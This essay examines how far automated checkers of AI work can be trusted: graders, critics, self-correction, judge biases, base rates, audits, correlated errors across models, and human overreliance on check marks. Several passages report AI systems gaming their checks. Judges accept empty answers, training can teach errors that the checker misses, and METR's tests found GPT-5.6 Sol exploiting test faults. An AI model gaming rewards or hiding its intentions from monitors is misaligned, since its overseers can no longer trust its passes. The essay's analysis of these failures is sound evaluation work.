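The proof grader then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. That model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for wrongly claiming success. In the mode that used the most compute, the system wrote many proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students in which the highest human score was 90.

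This is good evidence that a trained grader can help a model write better proofs, but weaker evidence about grading research, because competition proofs are short and the problems have known solutions. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had language models without such training grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the models gave up to 20 times as many marks as human experts did. Those models are now obsolete, but the result shows that a model's scores can be very misleading if no one has compared them with expert grading.

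### Errors in research papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of the models they tested, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one of the 91. The other models found almost none.

Bianchi and colleagues reported a much better result later that year in *To Err Is Human*. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers and asked it to find objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated figures. Experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker proposed correct fixes for about three quarters of the mistakes it identified.

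Newer models explain only part of the difference. Son and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it matched a recorded error, so a real but unrecorded mistake would have counted as a false alarm. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any real mistake, which makes a high share of correct reports much easier to achieve. But an 83% confirmation rate doesn't measure how many serious errors the checker missed. Such a checker can help someone who wants a list of things to fix, but deciding whether to rely on a paper requires knowing about the errors the checker would miss.

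### The Masullo draft

In November 2026, readers used AI models to look for errors in a far longer work, Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement*, when he posted the draft, that it was "so far looking good", and he hoped that others would check it quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

Hours later, he announced that readers using AI had reported problems, but he gave no details and took no position on whether the proof's strategy was correct, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that he said the problems had to be resolved to mathematicians' satisfaction before anyone could verify the proof.

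The Chinese news agency 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) describes a summary by the mathematician John Baez of problems in the draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Readers using AI reported that one key calculation might be wrong and that one inference did not hold. The part of the draft that should reach the final conclusion was only a placeholder.

Anyone can confirm the last point without AI. Rzeczpospolita found a note on page 522 in which Masullo reminds himself to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. The faulty inference should also be fairly easy to confirm if someone can give a counterexample. The calculation that "might" be wrong is more like the warning about time zones and needs a specialist to settle it.

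As of 25 November, the draft proof had been neither accepted nor refuted. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps. 财联社 reports that he also described the manuscript as under major revision. The revision doesn't show that the AI-assisted reports were right, because Masullo was already working through Conrad's comments before the release. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* also says that the problems still had to be addressed.

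It is also unclear how many of the problems the AI models found were new to Masullo. He said that the draft was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he knew of many imperfections in it. He had planned to spend about another year revising it, and may already have known about some of the reported problems. No one knows how many false reports the same models produced, so the case cannot be used to estimate their accuracy.

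Alpöge's proof and Masullo's draft show the difference between a proof kernel and a critic. Specialists could rely on the kernels that accepted Alpöge's proof, although nobody understood the proof. AI critics raised objections to Masullo's 940-page draft within hours, but human experts had to decide whether the objections were right. If the critics had found nothing, mathematicians would still have had to read the whole draft.

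### When a model can check its own work

The easiest way to have an AI model check an answer is to ask the model that produced it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking models to review their answers and correct any mistakes. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

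Huang and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When they did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but a user who already had the correct answers would not need the model.

Later work showed that training can change this. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a version of Google's Gemini for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems by 11.2 percentage points, whereas afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also often fix mistakes along the way. The title of Huang and colleagues' paper was reasonable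 in 2023 but no longer describes the best systems.

Self-checking can still fail because a model treats its own text differently from other people's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. On average, the 14 models tested, most of them not trained for long reasoning, failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%. The models could evidently recognise the errors but tended to continue from what they had already written.

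A simple precaution is to start a new session and present the work as someone else's. When porting Bun, Sumner similarly hid the writing model's reasoning from the instances that reviewed the code. Judging by OpenAI's figures, this can work even when one company's models both write and review the code. Authors acted on 46% of the Codex reviewer's comments on Codex-written code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code.

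Checking its answers in a new session does not give a model knowledge it lacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model gains from checking its own answers, which they call the *generation-verification gap*. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right, then checks them and accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 accepted answers, 50 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 83% and the gap is 23 percentage points. If the model had accepted 90% of both the right and the wrong answers, accuracy would still be 60% and the gap would be zero.

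Song and colleagues found that the gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, grew with the amount of computing used to train a model. It also depended strongly on the task. Models gained from checking their mathematics but gained almost nothing on factual questions, where checking an answer such as a date is no easier than recalling it. An easy check helps only if the model can do it reliably, and for sudoku only the largest models gained much, although checking a grid is far easier than filling it in.

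Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that models were generally more useful for checking answers from another family of models than for checking their own. They tended to accept wrong answers that resembled the ones they would have given. Using models from two companies reduces this problem but does not remove it, because those models can also make the same errors.

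Self-checks are most reliable when they use evidence from outside the model. If the AI that wrote `overlap` runs it on ten pairs of bookings, the results don't depend on the AI's opinion of its code. But the AI still has to choose the right pairs and know the correct answers.

### Biases in model judges

Model judges are popular because they can compare thousands of answers at little cost. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also described several biases unrelated to the quality of an answer.

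A model shows *position bias* when it prefers an answer because of where it appears. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Anyone can test for this bias by running each comparison in both orders, and can then count a changed verdict as a tie.

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues padded answers that contained lists with reworded copies of the list items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Stronger judges have subtler versions of the problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one model's win rate on a popular test ranged from 22.9% when asked to be concise to 64.3% when asked to be verbose. A statistical correction for length narrowed the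 range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to recognise their own writing and found that the better a model could do this, the more it favoured that writing. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers to separate bias from justified preference. Much of the preference in stronger models was justified, since those models were more often right. But a strong model was still likely to prefer its own answer when that answer was wrong, so it may miss the errors a user needs it to catch.

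Judges can also fail in ways that no human examiner would. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges empty answers, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". The judges were meant to compare each answer with the correct one, but several, including well-known commercial models, often marked the empty answers as correct. A model trained with such a judge could learn the trick and earn rewards without solving the problems.

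These figures come from models that newer ones have replaced, so they are more useful as a list of faults to test for than as current error rates. A user can measure a judge's current error rate by giving it a few dozen outputs of known quality, including some with planted errors and some padded with useless text. Requiring the judge to identify a specific error before it lowers a score also helps, because a person can then check whether the error is real.

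## How much a pass is worth

The chance that a passed output is wrong depends on how often the checker misses errors, how often it raises false alarms, and what share of the outputs were wrong before checking.

### The same checker on good and bad work

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 short programs and 200 of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the wrong programs and rejects 10% of the good ones. It passes 40 wrong programs and 720 good ones, so 5.3% of the programs it passes are wrong. If 500 of the programs were wrong instead, the same checker would pass 100 wrong ones and 450 good ones, and 18.2% of the programs it passed would be wrong.

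The share of outputs that are wrong before the check is the *base rate*. The table shows its effect on this checker.

| Base rate | Wrong outputs among passes | Good outputs among rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 93% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 11% |
| 80% | 47% | 3% |

If 1% of programs are wrong, almost every program that passes is correct, but so are most of the programs the checker rejects. A programmer who looked only at the rejections might think the checker was useless.

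The calculation is quicker with the ratio of wrong programs to good ones. At a base rate of 20%, that ratio is 1 to 4. The checker passes 20% of the wrong programs and 90% of the good ones, so a pass multiplies the ratio by 20/90, or 2/9. The ratio becomes 1 to 18, which means 5.3% of the programs that pass are wrong. The multiplier depends only on the checker, so a user can apply it to any base rate.

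Users who don't know the base rate of errors can estimate it from the share of outputs that pass. This checker passes 76% of outputs when the base rate is 20% and 55% when it is 50%, so a sudden fall in the pass rate is a reason to trust the remaining passes less. The estimate assumes that the checker still catches 80% of errors, but errors on harder tasks are often harder to detect. If the catch rate fell to 60% as the base rate rose to 50%, about 31% of passes would be wrong.

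### Planted errors and random audits

Mutation testing measures a test suite by planting errors in code and counting how many the tests catch. The same method can measure the catch rate of any checker. Running the checker on outputs that experts have confirmed as correct gives its false alarm rate.

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of a checker's catch rate. If a checker finds 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. At a base rate of 20%, about 3% to 8% of its passes would then be wrong. Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. The citation checker described earlier caught most deliberate mismatches but far fewer real ones.

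Experts can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of the checker's passes. This directly measures the share of passes that are wrong, so nobody needs to know the base rate or the catch rate. If an audit of n passes finds no errors, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit of about 3/n for that share, with 95% confidence. This is because, when a share p of all passes is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. For an audit of 300 passes, the limit is about 1% if there are no errors and about 1.6% if there is one.

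The rule assumes that the experts recognise every error they see. If they notice only 80% of errors, auditing 300 passes is like auditing 240 perfectly, and the limit becomes 1.25%. The sample must also be random, because the passes that users happen to examine may be the easiest ones to understand.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes auditing 3,000 passes without finding an error. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion, or about 95 years at one a second. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also doubt that combining several programs would solve the problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently.

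### Errors in the answer key

Many checkers compare outputs with an answer key, and the key can be wrong. The SWE-bench audits described earlier found such errors in tests of code. There were also errors in the answer key for FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

When Epoch AI reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time early on, it found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and a human review followed.

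According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the 12 June version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

An unlucky sample could explain part of the difference between 5% and 42%, and the two reviews may have counted different kinds of error. But the first reviewers probably missed many errors, even though they were expert mathematicians. The correction also casts doubt on conclusions that relied on the old key. Using its 10% assumption, Epoch had estimated that 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of those problems may have been faulty rather than too hard.

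Correcting an answer key once may not be enough. *SALUS* (2026) examines BIRD, a benchmark in which an AI has to turn ordinary questions into database queries. A manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks, out of 1,534, found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers had also reviewed the benchmark by hand, but their November 2025 update changed only 21 of those 68 tasks.

A faulty key is especially misleading when the AI or the checker is more accurate than the key. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on 2% of items and the key is wrong on a different 5%. The two will disagree on 7% of items, so the checker will appear 93% accurate, although the key is wrong in five of every seven disagreements. Experts should settle the disagreements before anyone counts them as the checker's errors. They should also audit some items on which the two agree, since both can be wrong in the same way.

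### Whether a second checker helps

A second checker with the same error rates would lower the share of wrong programs among those that pass from 5.3% to 1.2%, if its errors were independent of the first checker's. It would catch 32 of the 40 wrong programs that the first checker passed and reject 72 of the 720 good ones, leaving 8 wrong programs among 656.

If the second checker makes exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 5.3%. If it misses the same wrong programs but rejects different good ones, the figure rises to 5.8%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. A second checker that caught half of the first one's misses and had independent false alarms would lower the figure to 3.0%.

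Engineers faced the same question before AI wrote code. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the answer most versions gave, a method called *N-version programming*. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals call for launching an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

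The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Some faults came from shared misconceptions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers.

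Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one application and had not shown that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, which led to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On 429 of a million further tests, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different models, agent tools or languages did not remove the shared failures.

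The most common error was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. A program with this error would wrongly report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

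Voting still helped: across all possible groups of three programs, the majority failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gap came from one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing one program's unusual errors but does much less about errors that most of the group share.

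### Language models make similar mistakes

Language models from different companies train on much of the same text, so they may share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

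Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, that model tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions that it got wrong.

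Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Measuring this requires care, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. A standard measure of shared error is

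(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the measure would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. Among the 130 models they studied, more accurate models were more similar, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Their data came from multiple-choice tests, so the pattern may be weaker for code or long written answers.

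Two studies from 2026 estimate how much evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth only 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine were right on 290, so up to 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

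*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth about as much as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, instruction style or random starting point of training did not eliminate the errors the judges shared.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

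A second model can still be a useful checker despite these results. Its value depends on how many of the first checker's missed errors it catches, which a user can measure directly. Two checkers that are each very accurate can add very little to each other if they miss the same errors.

### Retrying until something passes

An AI can keep trying until its work passes. Suppose it is right on 1% of attempts at a very hard problem, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong.

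This percentage is the same for the first attempt as for the hundredth, but retrying increases the number of accepted answers. With one attempt, about 94% of such problems would end with a rejection, and the user would know that the AI had failed. If the AI can retry without limit, every problem ends with an accepted answer.

The effect is clearer with a mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of attempts at 800 easy problems and 1% of attempts at 200 hard ones, and the checker is the same as before.

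| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted answer | Wrong accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 736 | 14 (1.9%) |
| 3 | 833 | 32 (3.9%) |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 171 (17%) |

The AI's accuracy per attempt and the checker's accuracy are the same in all three rows. Unlimited retries raise the share of wrong answers because the AI can retry the hard problems it fails until the checker passes a wrong answer. An audit that allowed one attempt per problem would therefore greatly overstate the system's reliability with unlimited attempts.

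A related mistake is to rerun a critic model on unchanged work after it reports an error. Critics can give different verdicts on the same text. If a critic accepts a particular wrong answer 20% of the time and its verdicts are independent, it has an 89% chance of accepting that answer at least once in ten runs.

### Training against a checker

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A checker becomes a target when developers use its verdicts to reward an AI during training. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and a false pass earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training can increase both.

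This can reduce the value of a pass even if the AI improves. Suppose that before training, 20% of outputs are wrong and the checker catches 80% of them, as in the first example. After training, only 10% of outputs are wrong, but the checker catches just 10% of them. It rejects 10% of good outputs both before and after training. The pass rate rises from 76% to 90%, but the share of passed outputs that are wrong also rises, from 5.3% to 10%.

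If an AI learns during training to make errors that the checker misses, a developer who watches only the pass rate will see steady progress. Errors planted before training won't reveal the problem either, because the AI now makes different ones. To detect it, the developer needs fresh audits or a separate checker that wasn't used in training. If the pass rate rises on the training checker but not on the separate one, the AI has probably learned something specific to the training checker.

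### Three answers from the same test

Even the definition of a pass can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task that the model can complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

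METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. There were three ways to treat these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
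| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It also still counts undetected cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

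METR considers none of these estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems, but based this on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Building a more reliable check

Layers of checking are most useful when there are different reasons to trust each one. For a program that calculates invoices, a type checker can rule out mixing dollars with cents, and tests can compare the program's totals with past invoices that customers have already paid. A critic model can then look for cases that the tests omit. A second critic might miss the same errors as the first, but the past invoices don't depend on any model's judgement.

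Eigner and colleagues recommend combining tools such as formal proof and numerical calculation, and writing each tool's version of a claim directly from the original wording. Translating one tool's code into another's would carry over any misreading. They acknowledge that their design assumes tools trusted for different reasons will fail in different ways, which has not been established. Several proof kernels, for instance, will all accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

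When layers disagree, stopping is often better than taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. In office work, the output can go to a person when the layers disagree. Stopping on disagreement still doesn't catch errors that all the layers miss.

At least one check should be hidden from the AI that produces the work. A programmer can give the AI some tests to use while writing code and keep others for the final decision. The AI should not receive detailed results from the hidden tests, because after enough attempts it could learn their contents. Developers can also avoid training against a check they want to keep. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train against its models' written reasoning, since this reduces the pressure on a model to conceal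 its intentions there.

Every system that retries should limit the number of attempts and record all of them, including the failures. In the example with easy and hard problems, a limit of three attempts keeps wrong answers to 3.9% of accepted answers and leaves 167 problems without an answer. People know which problems these are and can work on them themselves or leave them unsolved.

People should also audit random passes for as long as the system is in use, with a fresh sample whenever the AI, the checker or the kind of task changes. It makes sense to sample passes that needed retries separately, because with the limit of three attempts, about 19% of the answers accepted on the second or third attempt are wrong, ten times the rate for answers accepted on the first. Only 97 of the 833 accepted answers needed retries, so experts could check all of those.

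## Overreliance on automated checkers

The calculations in the previous section take a checker's error rates as given and do not account for the person reading the verdict, who may check less carefully after seeing it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself. With checkers, it often takes the form of a *green-checkmark effect*, in which people treat a pass on a narrow check as general approval and look less closely at whatever the checker did not cover.

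Suppose an AI changes the discount rule in a company's invoicing program. The programmer who has to approve the change sees "All checks passed" and two comments from an AI reviewer. The programmer could go wrong in four ways.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing an error that the checker missed | The programmer overlooks a rounding error that they would have noticed without the message |
| Accepting a false alarm | The AI reviewer objects to correct code, and the programmer "fixes" it |
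| Stretching the verdict | The tests cover only the old prices, but the programmer takes the pass to mean that the new discount is right |
| Trusting unmarked items | The reviewer commented on two functions, so the programmer assumes that the other ten are fine |

Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, breast screening, word processors and news headlines, so it applies to AI output only by analogy. Two of the experiments below, on AI fact-checks and on AI answers with citations, used text written by a language model. None of the experiments tests the effect of a check mark beside AI-written code. At the company studied by He and colleagues, approvals without comment roughly doubled as AI review spread. Overreliance could explain this, but so could reviewer fatigue, because the volume of code was also growing.

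### Missing what the checker missed

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid. Skitka gives the details in a longer report in *Automation*. Eighty students tracked a moving target in a basic flight simulator and responded to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. For half the students, an aid announced the events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

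Students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students thought the aid missed events more often than it did. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who saw the aid as taking over responsibility for the monitoring tended to miss more events.

People can also rely too much on computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. *The message matters* summarises experiments in which people missed fewer cancers when the software marked the right place, but missed more than people without the software when it failed to mark a cancer.

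Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support* that complacency is too simple an explanation for this. In their research on breast screening, the software could make decisions worse even when its users said they distrusted it. They suggest several other causes. A reader of mammograms who has to dismiss many false marks may run out of time to search the rest of the image. A reader who would normally call a woman back over a borderline feature may instead let it go if the software doesn't mark it. A programmer could easily treat a slightly odd line of code the same way.

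Even skilled people can rely too much on a checker. The San Mateo Daily Journal reports a study by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, in which 33 students proofread a one-page business letter. Half used Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checker. Without it, students with high verbal test scores made 5 errors on average and the others made 12.3. With it, the averages were 16 and 17, so the stronger students lost nearly all their advantage. The checker did help with the mistakes it flagged correctly. But in the full study of 65 students, stronger students who used the checker missed about twice as many of the mistakes it didn't flag as those who worked without it.

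### Accepting false alarms

Both groups of students also spoiled correct text by following the checker's wrong suggestions. Professional editors can do this too. Oxford University Press (2007) says the *New York Times* printed "trustiness", Microsoft Word's first suggestion, instead of "truthiness", a word made famous by the comedian Stephen Colbert.

Unlike a writer who may have nothing more reliable to consult than a spell checker, the students in Skitka's study had gauges and a map that contradicted each of the aid's six wrong instructions. They still followed 65% of them. The problem is not limited to beginners. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. They knew of five other indicators that could have confirmed a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down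 an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember expected signs that were not there. If programmers do this too, their own reports of whether they verified an AI reviewer's comment will be unreliable.

The evidence from breast screening is harder to interpret. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* examined 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones. Even in the normal cases, readers were more likely to call a woman back if the software had marked her images, and more likely still if the marks were larger. But the marks may not have caused these decisions, because readers might have found the same harmless features suspicious without them.

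An experiment with AI fact-checks avoids this difficulty by assigning people to conditions at random. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT wrongly called four of the 20 true headlines false. Among people asked whether they believed the headlines, belief in those four was about 13 percentage points lower when ChatGPT's answer appeared with them.

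### Stretching the verdict

Alberdi and colleagues point out that the designers of the breast-screening software meant its marks only to alert readers to areas they might have overlooked. Under the instructions, a reader who had decided to call a woman back was therefore not allowed to change that decision after seeing the marks. A reader who does so treats the absence of an alert as a diagnosis. A programmer makes the same mistake by treating a clean type check as evidence that a discount is correct.

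Web browsers used to encourage a similar mistake by showing a padlock beside the web address when the connection was encrypted. Many people took the padlock to mean that the site was honest, but a fraudulent site can have an encrypted connection too.

Citations may make people trust an AI answer more even when the links have nothing to do with it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant links from a web search, and others saw random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points. The effect of random citations was about 0.27 points smaller, so they still raised trust by roughly 0.13 points.

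The increase in trust from random citations is very small, and it may disappear if people even glance at the links. When people had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. But they checked at least one citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, even though Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its address as a check.

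People can become more confident in a claim even when a checker reaches no verdict on it. ChatGPT gave uncertain answers about two of the false headlines in DeVerna's experiment, and those answers increased belief in the headlines by about 9 percentage points. Two headlines are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a message such as "no conclusion reached" may reassure people when it should worry them.

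### Trusting whatever has no mark

If a website labels some false headlines as false, readers may conclude that the unlabelled ones are true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in two experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without labels, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When a red "FALSE" stamp appeared on three quarters of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those with the stamp but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without it.

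This is not necessarily bad reasoning. If a share p of all headlines is true, and fact-checkers label a share c of the false ones without ever mislabelling a true one, then the chance that an unlabelled headline is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Half the headlines in the experiment were true, so p was 0.5, and c was 0.75. The formula gives an 80% chance that an unlabelled headline was true, up from 50% without labels. People were right, on average, to trust unlabelled headlines more, but that trust also made them more willing to share false headlines that the fact-checkers had not labelled.

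The total effect depends on how many false headlines get a label. Based on this experiment's figures, labelling fewer than about a third of them would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may be smaller if people believe fact-checkers examine only a few headlines.

The formula also shows what a programmer can infer when an AI reviewer doesn't flag a function. Suppose 10% of functions contain an error, and the reviewer catches half the errors in the functions it checks and raises no false alarms. A function that it checked and didn't flag is then about 95% likely to be correct, up from 90%. A function that it never checked is still 90% likely to be correct. If both kinds of function look the same on the screen, the programmer can't tell which probability applies.

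In Pennycook and colleagues' other experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of headlines on a scale from 0 to 1, and the label was less noticeable: "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The average rating of unlabelled false headlines rose only from 0.220 to 0.229. A subtle label apparently does little harm, but it also helps little, since the average for labelled headlines fell only to 0.187.

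### When people do better with an aid

In the flight-simulator study, students averaged 88.7 correct responses on 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it, according to Skitka's longer report. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 on which it failed. The abstract of the flight-simulator paper says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of those 12 events but not of all 100.

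These figures also suggest roughly how unreliable an aid must be before people do better without it. If the students had relied on the aid equally whatever its failure rate, it would have become harmful once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. People would probably rely less on such a poor aid, so the real threshold may be higher. This estimate also treats all events as equally important, but missing an engine fire could easily outweigh 11 correct button presses.

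The results for breast screening are mixed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read images from 120 women, 31 of whom had cancer. The software increased the share of cancers they found from 32.2% to 42.1%, although it had marked the cancer in only about half of those women. It also increased the share of healthy women they would have called back from 16.9% to 23.9%. In real screening, only a few women in every thousand have cancer, so extra false alarms at a similar rate would far outnumber the extra cancers found.

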